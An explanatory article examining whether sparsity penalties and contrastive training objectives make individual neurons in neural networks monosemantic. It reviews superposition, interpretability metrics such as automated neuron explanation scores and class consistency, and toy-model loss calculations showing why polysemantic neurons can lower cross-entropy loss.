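# Do Sparsity Penalties and Contrastive Objectives Make Individual Neurons More Interpretable?

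## Neurons, features and the two training pressures

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain parts that do not fit this description. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means one hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

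Researchers would like to find out what a network has learned by checking which features each neuron responds to. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a particular angle, a dog's snout or text in Arabic script. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature across its whole range of activation, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons are common enough to make this neuron-by-neuron approach fail. Two kinds of training pressure might reduce their number. Sparsity penalties keep most neurons inactive or most connections cut, and contrastive objectives push apart the representations of unlike inputs.

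### Two polysemantic neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until it strongly excites a chosen neuron, produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts for this neuron. These had no common element, which is evidence against the neuron responding to a shape they share.

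The mixture is starker in a small language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in this model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

Whether a neuron counts as representing one feature or several depends on whether the things it responds to are judged "unrelated". InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires for dog heads facing either left or right. Olah and colleagues traced how the network detects the two cases separately and then combines them, and they count the result as one feature, a dog head in any pose. No formal test separates this neuron from the cat-and-car one. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede that a cat's paw and the front of a car might have something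 deep in common that people don't see, though they think the simpler explanation is that the network has grouped unrelated things together.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so nobody can interpret it in isolation.

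### Superposition and the neuron axes

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies how this can work in very small networks.

A layer with only two dimensions can store three features. The features can be represented as three arrows of length 1 that start at the same point and are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the layer's state is the first arrow. To read off how strongly each feature is present, we take the dot product of the state with each arrow, which gives 1 for the first feature and −½ for each of the other two. We then apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, to get the correct result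 of 1, 0, 0. When two features are present together, the state is the sum of their arrows, and each of the two reads as ½ instead of 1. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If features are rare, they seldom coincide, so interference does little harm to the network's performance.

At least two of the triangle's corners lie off the page's two axes, however the triangle is turned. A feature whose arrow lies off the axes affects both coordinates, so each coordinate, recorded on its own, responds to several features.

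Something like this seems to happen in InceptionV1. One of its middle layers has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The case is less settled for large language models. Researchers observe polysemanticity, whereas superposition is a proposed cause of it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis for these models, and add that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish it.

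In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect features to line up with neurons. A word embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word, feeds only into linear operations, so one could rotate all the embeddings, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have the same network with entirely different coordinates. Doing this in an MLP layer would change what the layer computes, because its nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the nonlinearity acts along the neuron axes, they are called a privileged basis.

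A privileged basis allows features to align with individual neurons and somewhat encourages them to, because a feature with its own neuron can pass through the nonlinearity undisturbed. But ordinary training can still leave features spread across neurons if the layer benefits enough from representing extra features.

### Few active neurons, or few connections

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. No part of that loss refers to individual neurons, and the simplest remedy is to add a part that does. Write $h$ for the list of activations in a hidden layer. The L1 penalty adds their absolute values:

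$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much task performance the experimenter will give up for lower activations. The penalty pushes every nonzero activation toward zero with equal strength, so many weak activations end at exactly zero. The penalty also depends on a feature's direction. A feature that activates one neuron at strength 1 adds 1 unit to the penalty, while the same feature spread evenly over $n$ neurons, as a vector of the same length, adds $\sqrt{n}$ units. This is the main reason to hope that an L1 penalty will pull features onto the neuron axes. However, halving every activation in a ReLU layer and doubling the outgoing weights halves the penalty without changing the output or silencing any neuron, so the method works as intended only if something also restrains the weights.

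TopK replaces the penalty with a hard limit: keep the $K$ largest activations in the layer and set the rest to zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built it into every MLP layer of a small language model:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $V_{\text{in}}$ holds the incoming weights and $V_{\text{out}}$ the outgoing ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons and $K$ is 8, so the layer's output on any token is a sum of at most eight columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, one for each active neuron. TopK only limits how many neurons are active, while the task loss favours whichever eight help most with the current token. They argue that when the layer is very wide and $K$ very small, each neuron has to specialise.

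Weight sparsity limits connections instead of activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They apply this to the whole network, including the token embeddings, and tighten the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many coordinates or using more neurons for it than it needs. It also gives the residual stream preferred axes, which it otherwise lacks, because a rotation would make the zeroed weights nonzero again.

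A model with few connections can still have many active neurons, because a neuron with three incoming weights may fire on every token. Gao and colleagues combine sparse weights with a mild limit on activations that leaves about one in four nonzero, so their models do not show the effect of weight sparsity alone.

### Objectives that compare inputs

Contrastive objectives come from a different line of work, whose aim was to learn useful representations of images, at first without any labels. The network, now called an encoder, maps each input $x$ to a vector $f(x)$. The experimenter makes two randomly altered copies of the same photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and treats them as a match; altered copies of other photographs serve as non-matches. The standard loss, InfoNCE, appears in this form in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*:

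$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right)}{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)\right)}$$

Here $x^+$ is the match, the $x_i^-$ are the $M$ non-matches, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random draws. The fraction is the probability of picking the match from the $M+1$ candidates when dot products measure similarity. An encoder that gives every candidate the same dot product has a loss of $\ln(M+1)$. The loss falls as the representations of the two copies of one photograph move closer together and those of other photographs move away.

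InfoNCE treats two different photographs of the same breed of dog as a non-match. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, changed this by counting inputs as matched when they share a label. From a batch of $N$ photographs they make $2N$ altered copies, and for copy $i$ the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

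The set $P(i)$ contains all the other copies with the same label as $i$, and $A(i)$ contains all the other copies of any label. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The total loss is the sum of the $L_i$, and it is lower when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others.

The vectors $z$ in this formula come from a small projection network that experimenters discard after training, keeping only the encoder. The encoder of Khosla and colleagues produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and the projection network compresses these to 128 before the loss is computed. The loss therefore affects the encoder's neurons only indirectly. Even at the layer where it applies, a contrastive loss depends only on dot products between whole vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together. An L1 penalty,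 by contrast, penalizes each neuron separately.

### Where the expectation came from

The hope that sparse activity would produce meaningful units is older than deep learning. Neuroscientists, Horace Barlow among them in 1961, proposed that brains represent what they sense with a small number of active cells out of many. Sparse coding turned the idea into mathematics. It writes each input as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary,

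$$x \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

and requires most of the weights $a_i$ to be zero for any one input. The dictionary may hold more patterns $d_i$ than the input has dimensions. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the method to natural images, and as Barez and colleagues recount, the patterns that emerged resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex to a surprising degree. Nobody had told the method what to look for. Demanding few active units had been enough to produce units that looked like real ones.

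Non-negative matrix factorisation was a second precedent. It approximates a table of non-negative numbers $V$, such as the pixel values of many photographs, by a product $WH$ of two matrices with no negative entries. If negative entries were allowed, a component could be a pattern that makes sense only after other components have cancelled parts of it. The constraint means that components can only add. When Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied the method to photographs of faces in 1999, the components were recognisable parts of a face.

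Wang and colleagues connect this precedent to contrastive training. They start from an earlier proof that a close relative of InfoNCE is equivalent to factorising a large table, $\bar{A} \approx FF^\top$, whose entries record how often two altered images come from the same original. No entry of the table is negative, so $F$ can be made non-negative too, for instance by ending the encoder with a ReLU. Contrastive training then becomes a form of non-negative factorisation. Two non-negative vectors have a dot product of zero only if no unit is active in both, so pushing unlike inputs apart means giving them different active units, which is much closer to what someone interpreting neurons wants. The argument depends on non-negativity, which ordinary contrastive losses do not impose.

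Neither precedent fully applies to a neuron in a trained network. Sparse coding and matrix factorisation use their units only to reproduce data. A language model uses its neurons to predict the next token, and a sparsity penalty only affects how they do so. Sparse coding can also enlarge its dictionary until every recurring pattern has an entry, but an MLP layer has a fixed width that may be far smaller than the number of features worth representing.

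Whether a training method makes neurons more interpretable involves several questions. One is whether activity becomes sparser, which researchers can measure by counting how often neurons fire. But a neuron that fires on only one token in ten thousand may still respond to unrelated things, such as citations and Korean text.

Another question is whether the neurons become easier to describe, meaning that a person or a language model can write a short description that predicts when a neuron fires. The answer can depend on which activations the describer sees. Elhage and colleagues found neurons in their toy models with one primary feature behind nearly all the strongest activations and other features behind the weaker ones. A description based on the strongest activations would fit those activations well but miss the other features the neuron responds to.

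The hardest question is whether each neuron ends up with one meaning across its whole range, because a neuron can respond to a single class and still have more than one meaning. If supervised contrastive training stopped the InceptionV1 neuron from responding to car fronts, for example, it would fire only for cats. A measure based on class labels would then rate it as perfectly selective, even though it still responded to both cats' faces and their legs.

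## How a neuron's interpretability is measured

Suppose a neuron in an image network has an activation of 0.9 for cats, 0.3 for each of ten things unrelated to cats or to one another, and zero for everything else. This neuron is polysemantic because it responds to eleven unrelated features, but researchers using any of several common measures would mistake it for a cat detector.

### When the features are known

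The most direct measure needs a complete list of features. In a small artificial network the experimenter has one, having invented the features and generated the inputs from them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, show the network each feature on its own at strength 1 and record how strongly each neuron responds. For each neuron they then compute

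$$r = \frac{\max_j a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present. Negative activations count as zero in the sum, and a tiny constant added to the sum prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. The ratio is the neuron's strongest response divided by the sum of its responses to all features, so a neuron that responds to a single feature has $r = 1$. For the cat neuron, $r = 0.9/(0.9 + 10 \times 0.3) = 0.9/3.9$, or about 0.23, which means that less than a quarter of its total response is to cats.

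Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if $r$ is above 0.999, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. The threshold is strict because their networks have 512 features. A neuron with a response of 1 to its main feature falls below it if its responses to the other 511 average more than about two millionths. Neurons can still meet the threshold because ReLU turns negative inputs into exact zeros.

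The ratio doesn't capture how the rest of the response is distributed. A neuron that responds equally to two features has $r = 0.5$, and so does a neuron with half its response to one feature and the other half spread over hundreds, though the first would be much easier to describe. The test also presents features one at a time, whereas about eight are present at once in Jermyn and colleagues' standard setting. A neuron that stays silent for each of two features alone may fire when they occur together.

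### Judging by the strongest examples

Nobody has a complete list of features for a trained language or image model, so researchers usually run the model on a large collection of inputs, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top ten or twenty. If these inputs have something in common, researchers use that as the neuron's label.

The top twenty examples for the cat neuron would all be cats, provided the collection contains that many. They would not show the neuron's weaker responses to the other ten things, which are not negligible. If all eleven things are equally common, ten out of every eleven inputs that activate the neuron have no cat in them, and each of those ten sends the next layer a signal a third as strong as the one for a cat. Elhage and colleagues relied on people's judgement of top examples in *Softmax Linear Units*, but later backed away from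 the measure.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They found that a neuron's activations could appear to encode one simple concept when they actually encoded something far more complex. They attribute this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. A researcher who looks at the sentences that most activate a neuron in one dataset may therefore see a clear pattern that does not hold for sentences from elsewhere.

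Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for linear combinations of activations, which are directions that mix several neurons. Sparsity penalties and contrastive training are supposed to make the neuron axes special, but coherent top examples for individual neurons don't show that they do unless the examples for mixed directions are less coherent.

### Descriptions written and tested by language models

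People are too slow to label hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automates the work in three steps. First, a language model (GPT-4 in the paper) receives text excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of excerpts that don't show the activations. Finally, the neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

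OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to its announcement, over 1,000 neurons (roughly one in 300) had a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. A description may score poorly because the neuron is polysemantic, because the neuron responds to one concept that people have no word for, or because the describing model is not good enough. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Average scores rose with the capability of the describing model, so scores from different studies are hard to compare unless the same models produced them.

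A high score is not conclusive either. Imagine a neuron in a language model with the same responses as the cat neuron, and suppose that all eleven things are rare and equally common in text. A simulator that has only the description "cats" and applies it perfectly would predict 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. The correlation with the real activations would be about

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.3^2}} \approx 0.69$$

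This score is far higher than most GPT-2 neurons achieve, even though the description leaves out ten of the neuron's eleven meanings. Correlation depends on squared activations, so the weak responses count for less. Adding extra top excerpts to the test makes cats a larger share of it and raises the score further.

The choice of test excerpts therefore matters a lot. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, use three versions of the procedure, two of them from OpenAI and one from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic:

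| Version | Tokens per excerpt | Excerpts for writing the description | Excerpts for testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top-and-random | 64 | 5 top | 5 top, 5 random |
| OpenAI, random-only | 64 | 5 top | 5 random |
| Anthropic | 8 | 15 top, 5 random, 22 from across the activation range | 10 top, 5 random, 22 from across the range, 10 top cut to 3 tokens |

The top-and-random version tends to give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron fires for "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" can still score well, because the test will contain few other uses of "stop". Random excerpts alone would penalise such a description more fairly, but a neuron that rarely fires may not fire on any of the five used.

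The Anthropic version covers the whole range of activation, so it is the best of the three at detecting weak secondary meanings. But Bai and Ma describe it as "biased to sparse activations" because its excerpts are so short. Finding the one active token is easier among eight tokens than among 64.

The version of the score can determine which units appear more interpretable. Bai and Ma built CRATE, a transformer with a sparse coding step in every layer, and then fitted sparse autoencoders to it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units. On a scale where 100 points is a perfect correlation, the autoencoder's units scored 34.8 points higher than CRATE's own neurons on the Anthropic version, but 10.2 points lower on the top-and-random version.

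The choice of simulating model can also change which network scores higher. In the second layer of Bai and Ma's two-layer models, CRATE scored 8.0 points and a GPT-2-style transformer 4.4 when the simulator had 7 billion parameters, but CRATE scored 7.1 and the transformer 7.8 when it had 70 billion. Bai and Ma say that the choice of simulator does not affect their essential conclusions. That may be true of the averages, but a gap of a few points in a single layer is weak evidence that one network is more interpretable.

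Another approach is to test whether a description is literally true. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies two such tests to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The first is whether the neuron fires on every text that refers to the described concept and on no others. The second is whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test and little or no success on the second.

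### Class labels

Image datasets usually come with class labels, which make an easier test possible. Wang and colleagues measure a neuron's class consistency rate, which is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. In a dataset with equal numbers of images of cats and of each of the ten other things, the cat neuron's rate is one in eleven, or 9%. The rate does reflect the weak responses, but it doesn't depend on how weak they are. If the neuron's response to the other ten were 0.001 instead of 0.3, its rate would still be 9%.

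The rate also depends on how often a neuron is active. In an encoder that does not end in a ReLU, every neuron has a nonzero value for nearly every image. If any nonzero value counts as activation, each neuron's rate will be close to 10% on a dataset with ten equally large classes, whatever the neuron responds to most strongly. The class selectivity index avoids this problem by comparing average responses.

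A more basic difficulty is that classes don't correspond one-to-one with features. A neuron that responds only to wheels has one meaning, but it will look impure because its activations are divided among cars, buses and bicycles. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and cat legs gets a perfect score, even though these are two features.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, apply labels to text, including parts of speech, news topics and emotions. They use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP units. For each label, they find the 80 neurons with the highest average activation. They then divide the number of neurons that appear in every label's set by the number that appear in at least one. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, this overlap was about 38% for four parts of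 speech.

High overlap does not necessarily mean that neurons combine several concepts. A neuron that activates strongly on all text will be in every set, even if its activation is unrelated to the labels. Low overlap can be misleading too, since a neuron in the sets for 13 of 14 labels does not count as shared.

Fereidouni and colleagues consider overlap too coarse, because a neuron can be active for several concepts at clearly different strengths. Their second measure compares the full distributions of activation. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a neuron's activation on inputs with label $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy in bits. The neuron's separability is the normalised Jensen–Shannon distance

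$$D_{\text{JS}} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no two of them overlap. It measures how well someone could work out the label from the neuron's activation.

That is useful for anyone who, like Fereidouni and colleagues, wants to suppress one concept without disturbing others. They also suggest that a neuron with well-separated responses "may still be considered monosemantic", which is harder to accept. A neuron that responds to every concept, with 0.1 for the first, 0.2 for the second, 0.3 for the third and so on, would have a perfect score.

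The formula also gives the cat neuron the same distance whether or not it responds to things other than cats. With eleven labels, its activation separates cats from the other ten but does not separate those ten from one another, which gives a distance of about 0.36. If the neuron were 0.9 for cats and 0 for everything else, it would separate the same groups and the distance would not change. Fereidouni and colleagues add a rule that sets the score to 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to one label. This improves the score of a neuron that responds only to cats, but it also gives a perfect score to any neuron that fires so rarely that its few activations happen to share a label, so the rule favours sparse neurons by construction.

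### Similarity between images

Labels are unnecessary if there is some other way to judge whether two images are alike. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use a second image encoder for this, one that has already been trained. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors in that encoder. A neuron's MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the neuron:

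$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The activations $\tilde a$ are rescaled so that the neuron's lowest value in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight, but neurons that rarely fire could not then reach the scores near 1 that Pach and colleagues report.)

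Suppose that two images have a similarity of 1 if they show the same thing and 0 if they don't, and that the eleven things are equally common. A neuron that responds only to cats then scores 1, and the cat neuron scores 19/169, or about 0.11. This score has an advantage over looking at top examples because it counts weak responses, and it does so without a list of features or classes.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed annotators the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 pairs, the majority choice of three annotators matched the score about 80% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The annotators saw only the top images, so the study does not test whether the score handles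 weak activations properly.

The score is also a doubtful way to compare dense neurons with sparse ones. Pach and colleagues applied it to CLIP, an image and text model trained with a contrastive objective. CLIP's own neurons had an average score of 0.0135 in every layer they examined, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.0004. The scores are probably this uniform because most neurons have a middling activation on most images, not because thousands of neurons are equally polysemantic. After rescaling, nearly all pairs of images would then have similar weights, and the score would be close to the average similarity of the whole dataset. When a different encoder was used to measure similarity, the neurons' average rose to about 0.48, again with almost no variation. A sparse neuron can score well above or below the dataset's average similarity, but a dense one stays near it even if the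 images that activate it most all show the same subject.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look for polysemanticity directly. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, convert them to vectors with CLIP, and sort the vectors into between two and five clusters. Three numbers describe the result:

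- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch it takes the average distance $a$ to patches in its own cluster and $b$ to those in the nearest other cluster, and computes $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. $S$ is the average over all patches.
- $Q$ is the normalised mutual information between clusters and class labels, which is 1 if each cluster corresponds to exactly one class and 0 if they are unrelated.
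- $D$ measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It is the gap between the similarity of the cluster's average vector to its best-matching text label and to its second-best, averaged over clusters.

Gupta and Kumar compare each number with the values that randomised data would give, and convert it to a scale on which 0.5 is chance level and values near 1 are very unlikely to arise by chance. The polysemanticity index is the product of the three converted numbers, so a neuron at chance level on all of them scores 0.125.

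The cat neuron would probably score low on this index, because its top 50 patches all show cats and any clusters among them would be poses or breeds. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their method can miss polysemanticity at moderate levels of activation. A neuron that responds to cat faces and cat legs would also have trouble scoring high. If all its patches belong to one class, $Q$ stays at chance level and the index cannot exceed 0.5, however distinct the two clusters are.

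The calibration has a flaw. Gupta and Kumar say they produce randomised data for $S$ by rotating all the patch vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters stay just as well separated and the comparison should find no difference. Yet they report that $S$ perfectly distinguishes real neurons in the network's last block from randomised ones, a result that the procedure as described could not produce. The rankings are not very stable either. Using the top 40 patches instead of 50 gives a ranking of neurons that correlates with the original at only 0.42, and the values of $D$ from two different text encoders correlate at about 0.21.

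An experiment in which they edited the images is more promising. For each of ten neurons with high scores, they replaced the patch that most activated the neuron. A replacement from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range, while one from an unrelated neuron lowered it. A patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered it, which is puzzling if the neuron really responds to both clusters.

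## What mathematical arguments predict

Researchers can avoid the difficulties of measurement by assuming a known list of features and calculating which arrangement of neurons gives the lowest loss. Training does not always reach that arrangement, and the assumed features are much simpler than those in real data. These mathematical arguments can still show whether a training pressure favors monosemantic neurons, and often it does not.

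### What an L1 penalty rewards

A feature of length 1 adds 1 to an L1 penalty if it lies on a neuron's axis and 1.41 if it is spread evenly over two neurons, so the penalty favours features on the axes. But it does not depend on which axis each feature lies on, so it does not push features onto separate neurons. Suppose that two features, each with a strength of 1, never occur together. The penalty is 1 whenever either is present, whether each has its own neuron or both share one. Sharing does not raise the penalty even when the features occur together and their activations add up, because one neuron at 2 adds as much to the penalty as two neurons at 1. Only the task loss can push the features apart, and it does so only if later layers need to distinguish them.

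This indifference matters even in a layer with more neurons than features. Two features can start out on the same neuron by chance, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a sparsity penalty can keep them there.

A penalty on squared activations instead favors putting features that occur together on separate neurons, because one neuron with an activation of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two neurons with activations of 1 add only 2. Theoretical neuroscientists model brain cells' energy use with penalties on activity. According to *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), an energy penalty and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative together explain why single cells become selective for single factors.

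*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that whether this happens depends on which combinations of factors occur. Take two factors that each vary between −1 and 1 and average 0. A neuron that follows one of them needs a baseline activity of 1 to avoid going negative, so the penalty on the baselines of two separate neurons is 1² + 1² = 2. If the factors are sometimes at their lowest together, a neuron that follows their sum needs a baseline of 2, which gives a penalty of 4. If they are never at their lowest together and the sum never drops below −1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1. Its penalty is then lower than that of two separate neurons unless the factors are strongly correlated. In one pair of experiments, removing a single data point turned a layer of single-factor neurons into one with mixed neurons.

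### Why one neuron takes on several features

Bricken and colleagues at first expected that forcing activations to be sparse would produce monosemantic neurons but greatly increase the loss. They would have accepted the higher loss, since even a poor language model with monosemantic neurons would have been useful for research. They later concluded that the approach could not work.

Suppose a language model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, so the model can make only two different predictions. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and that feature determines the next token. The model's cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct token.

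If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron fires. When it is silent, the model has to divide its prediction equally among the other three tokens. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model is always choosing between two equally likely tokens, and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

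The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. Superposition isn't involved, because a feature can't be spread across several neurons when there is only one. The neuron represents two features because an ambiguous signal about all four reduces the loss more than a clear signal about one.

The same reasoning explains why Bricken and colleagues found that neurons were not cleanly interpretable even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. This limit eliminates superposition, since a feature spread over several neurons would need them to fire together. Bricken and colleagues describe this result only briefly and give no scores, so it is hard to say how polysemantic the neurons were.

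### More features, and a limit on firing

Bricken and colleagues stop at four features, and the generalisation that follows is not theirs, though it uses the same steps. Let there be $n$ equally common features, and let the neuron fire for $k$ of them. The loss is

$$L(k) = \frac{k}{n}\ln k + \frac{n-k}{n}\ln(n-k)$$

which is lowest at $k = n/2$. If $q = k/n$ is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, the formula can be rewritten as

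$$L = \ln n - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

Here $\ln n$ is the loss of a model with no neuron. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the neuron's firing, which measures how much information the model gets from whether the neuron fired, and it is largest when the neuron fires half the time. With 1,000 features, the loss without the neuron is 6.91. A monosemantic neuron, which fires for only one feature, barely lowers the loss, to 6.90, while a neuron that fires for 500 features lowers it to 6.21.

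A sparsity limit would prevent the neuron from firing for 500 features. If the neuron can fire on at most 1% of inputs, the loss is lowest when it fires for ten features, the most the limit allows, because the loss keeps falling as $k$ rises towards $n/2$. The neuron becomes monosemantic only if the limit is below 0.2%, twice the frequency of a single feature.

Real features also differ in how common they are. The formula still holds if the entropy of the features replaces $\ln n$, so the loss depends only on how often the neuron fires. A neuron that fires for one feature occurring on 1% of inputs has the same loss as a neuron that fires for ten features, each occurring on a different 0.1%. A cap on firing frequency strict enough to force the rare features into separate neurons would make a neuron miss some occurrences of the common one.

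A penalty has the same problem as a cap. If each firing adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the loss, the best firing rate is about $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$, regardless of the number of features. With $\lambda = 2$, the neuron fires for one feature if there are four, but for 119 if there are 1,000.

Limiting activity does rule out one kind of polysemantic code. Two binary neurons can identify all four original features if neither fires for A, the first fires for B, the second fires for C and both fire for D. Each neuron then responds to two features, and the loss is zero. This code is impossible if only one neuron may fire at a time.

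The most important assumption is that there are fewer neurons than features. Consider a layer of 100 neurons, exactly one of which fires on each input, and 1,000 equally common features. If every neuron takes ten features, the loss is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If 99 neurons take one feature each and the last takes the other 901, the loss is 6.13. With 1,000 neurons, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero, so sharing neurons could not lower it. This may partly explain why the very wide language model that Korznikov and colleagues trained has neurons that are easier to describe than a dense model's (0.866 against 0.605 on their test), although nobody knows how many features its text contains.

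By contrast, assuming a binary neuron does not favour polysemanticity, because graded activation would favour it even more. A single neuron that could fire at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four features would let the model predict every token almost perfectly. For instance, the model could give token $i$ a score of $c\,(i a - i^2/2)$, where $a$ is the activation and $c$ is a large constant, so that the token with $i = a$ scores highest.

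The toy model also requires all information to pass through the neuron. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP layer, so information about B, C and D can still reach later layers even if a neuron ignores them. The argument therefore applies only to information the model cannot get by another route.

### The exception for squared error

The argument's other important assumption is that the model is trained on cross-entropy loss. Bricken and colleagues point out that a model trained on squared error may do equally well with polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, and may even do better with monosemantic ones if some features are more important than others.

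Repeating the calculation shows why. Let the target for each feature be a list of $n$ numbers with a 1 in that feature's place and 0 elsewhere. The best prediction for a group of $k$ features puts $1/k$ in each of their places, and its squared error is $1 - 1/k$. Averaged over both groups, the loss is

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) + \frac{n-k}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n-k}\right) = \frac{n-2}{n}$$

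The $k$ cancels, so with four features the loss is 0.5 whether the neuron fires for one feature or two. If the 1 in A's target is replaced with a 2, the loss is still 0.5 when the neuron fires for A alone but rises to 0.875 when the neuron fires for A and B.

Language models do not train on squared error, so this exception does not apply to their neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. But they expected the hidden units of a sparse autoencoder, called latents, to be more monosemantic than the neurons of the model it is fitted to, partly because sparse autoencoders do train on squared error.

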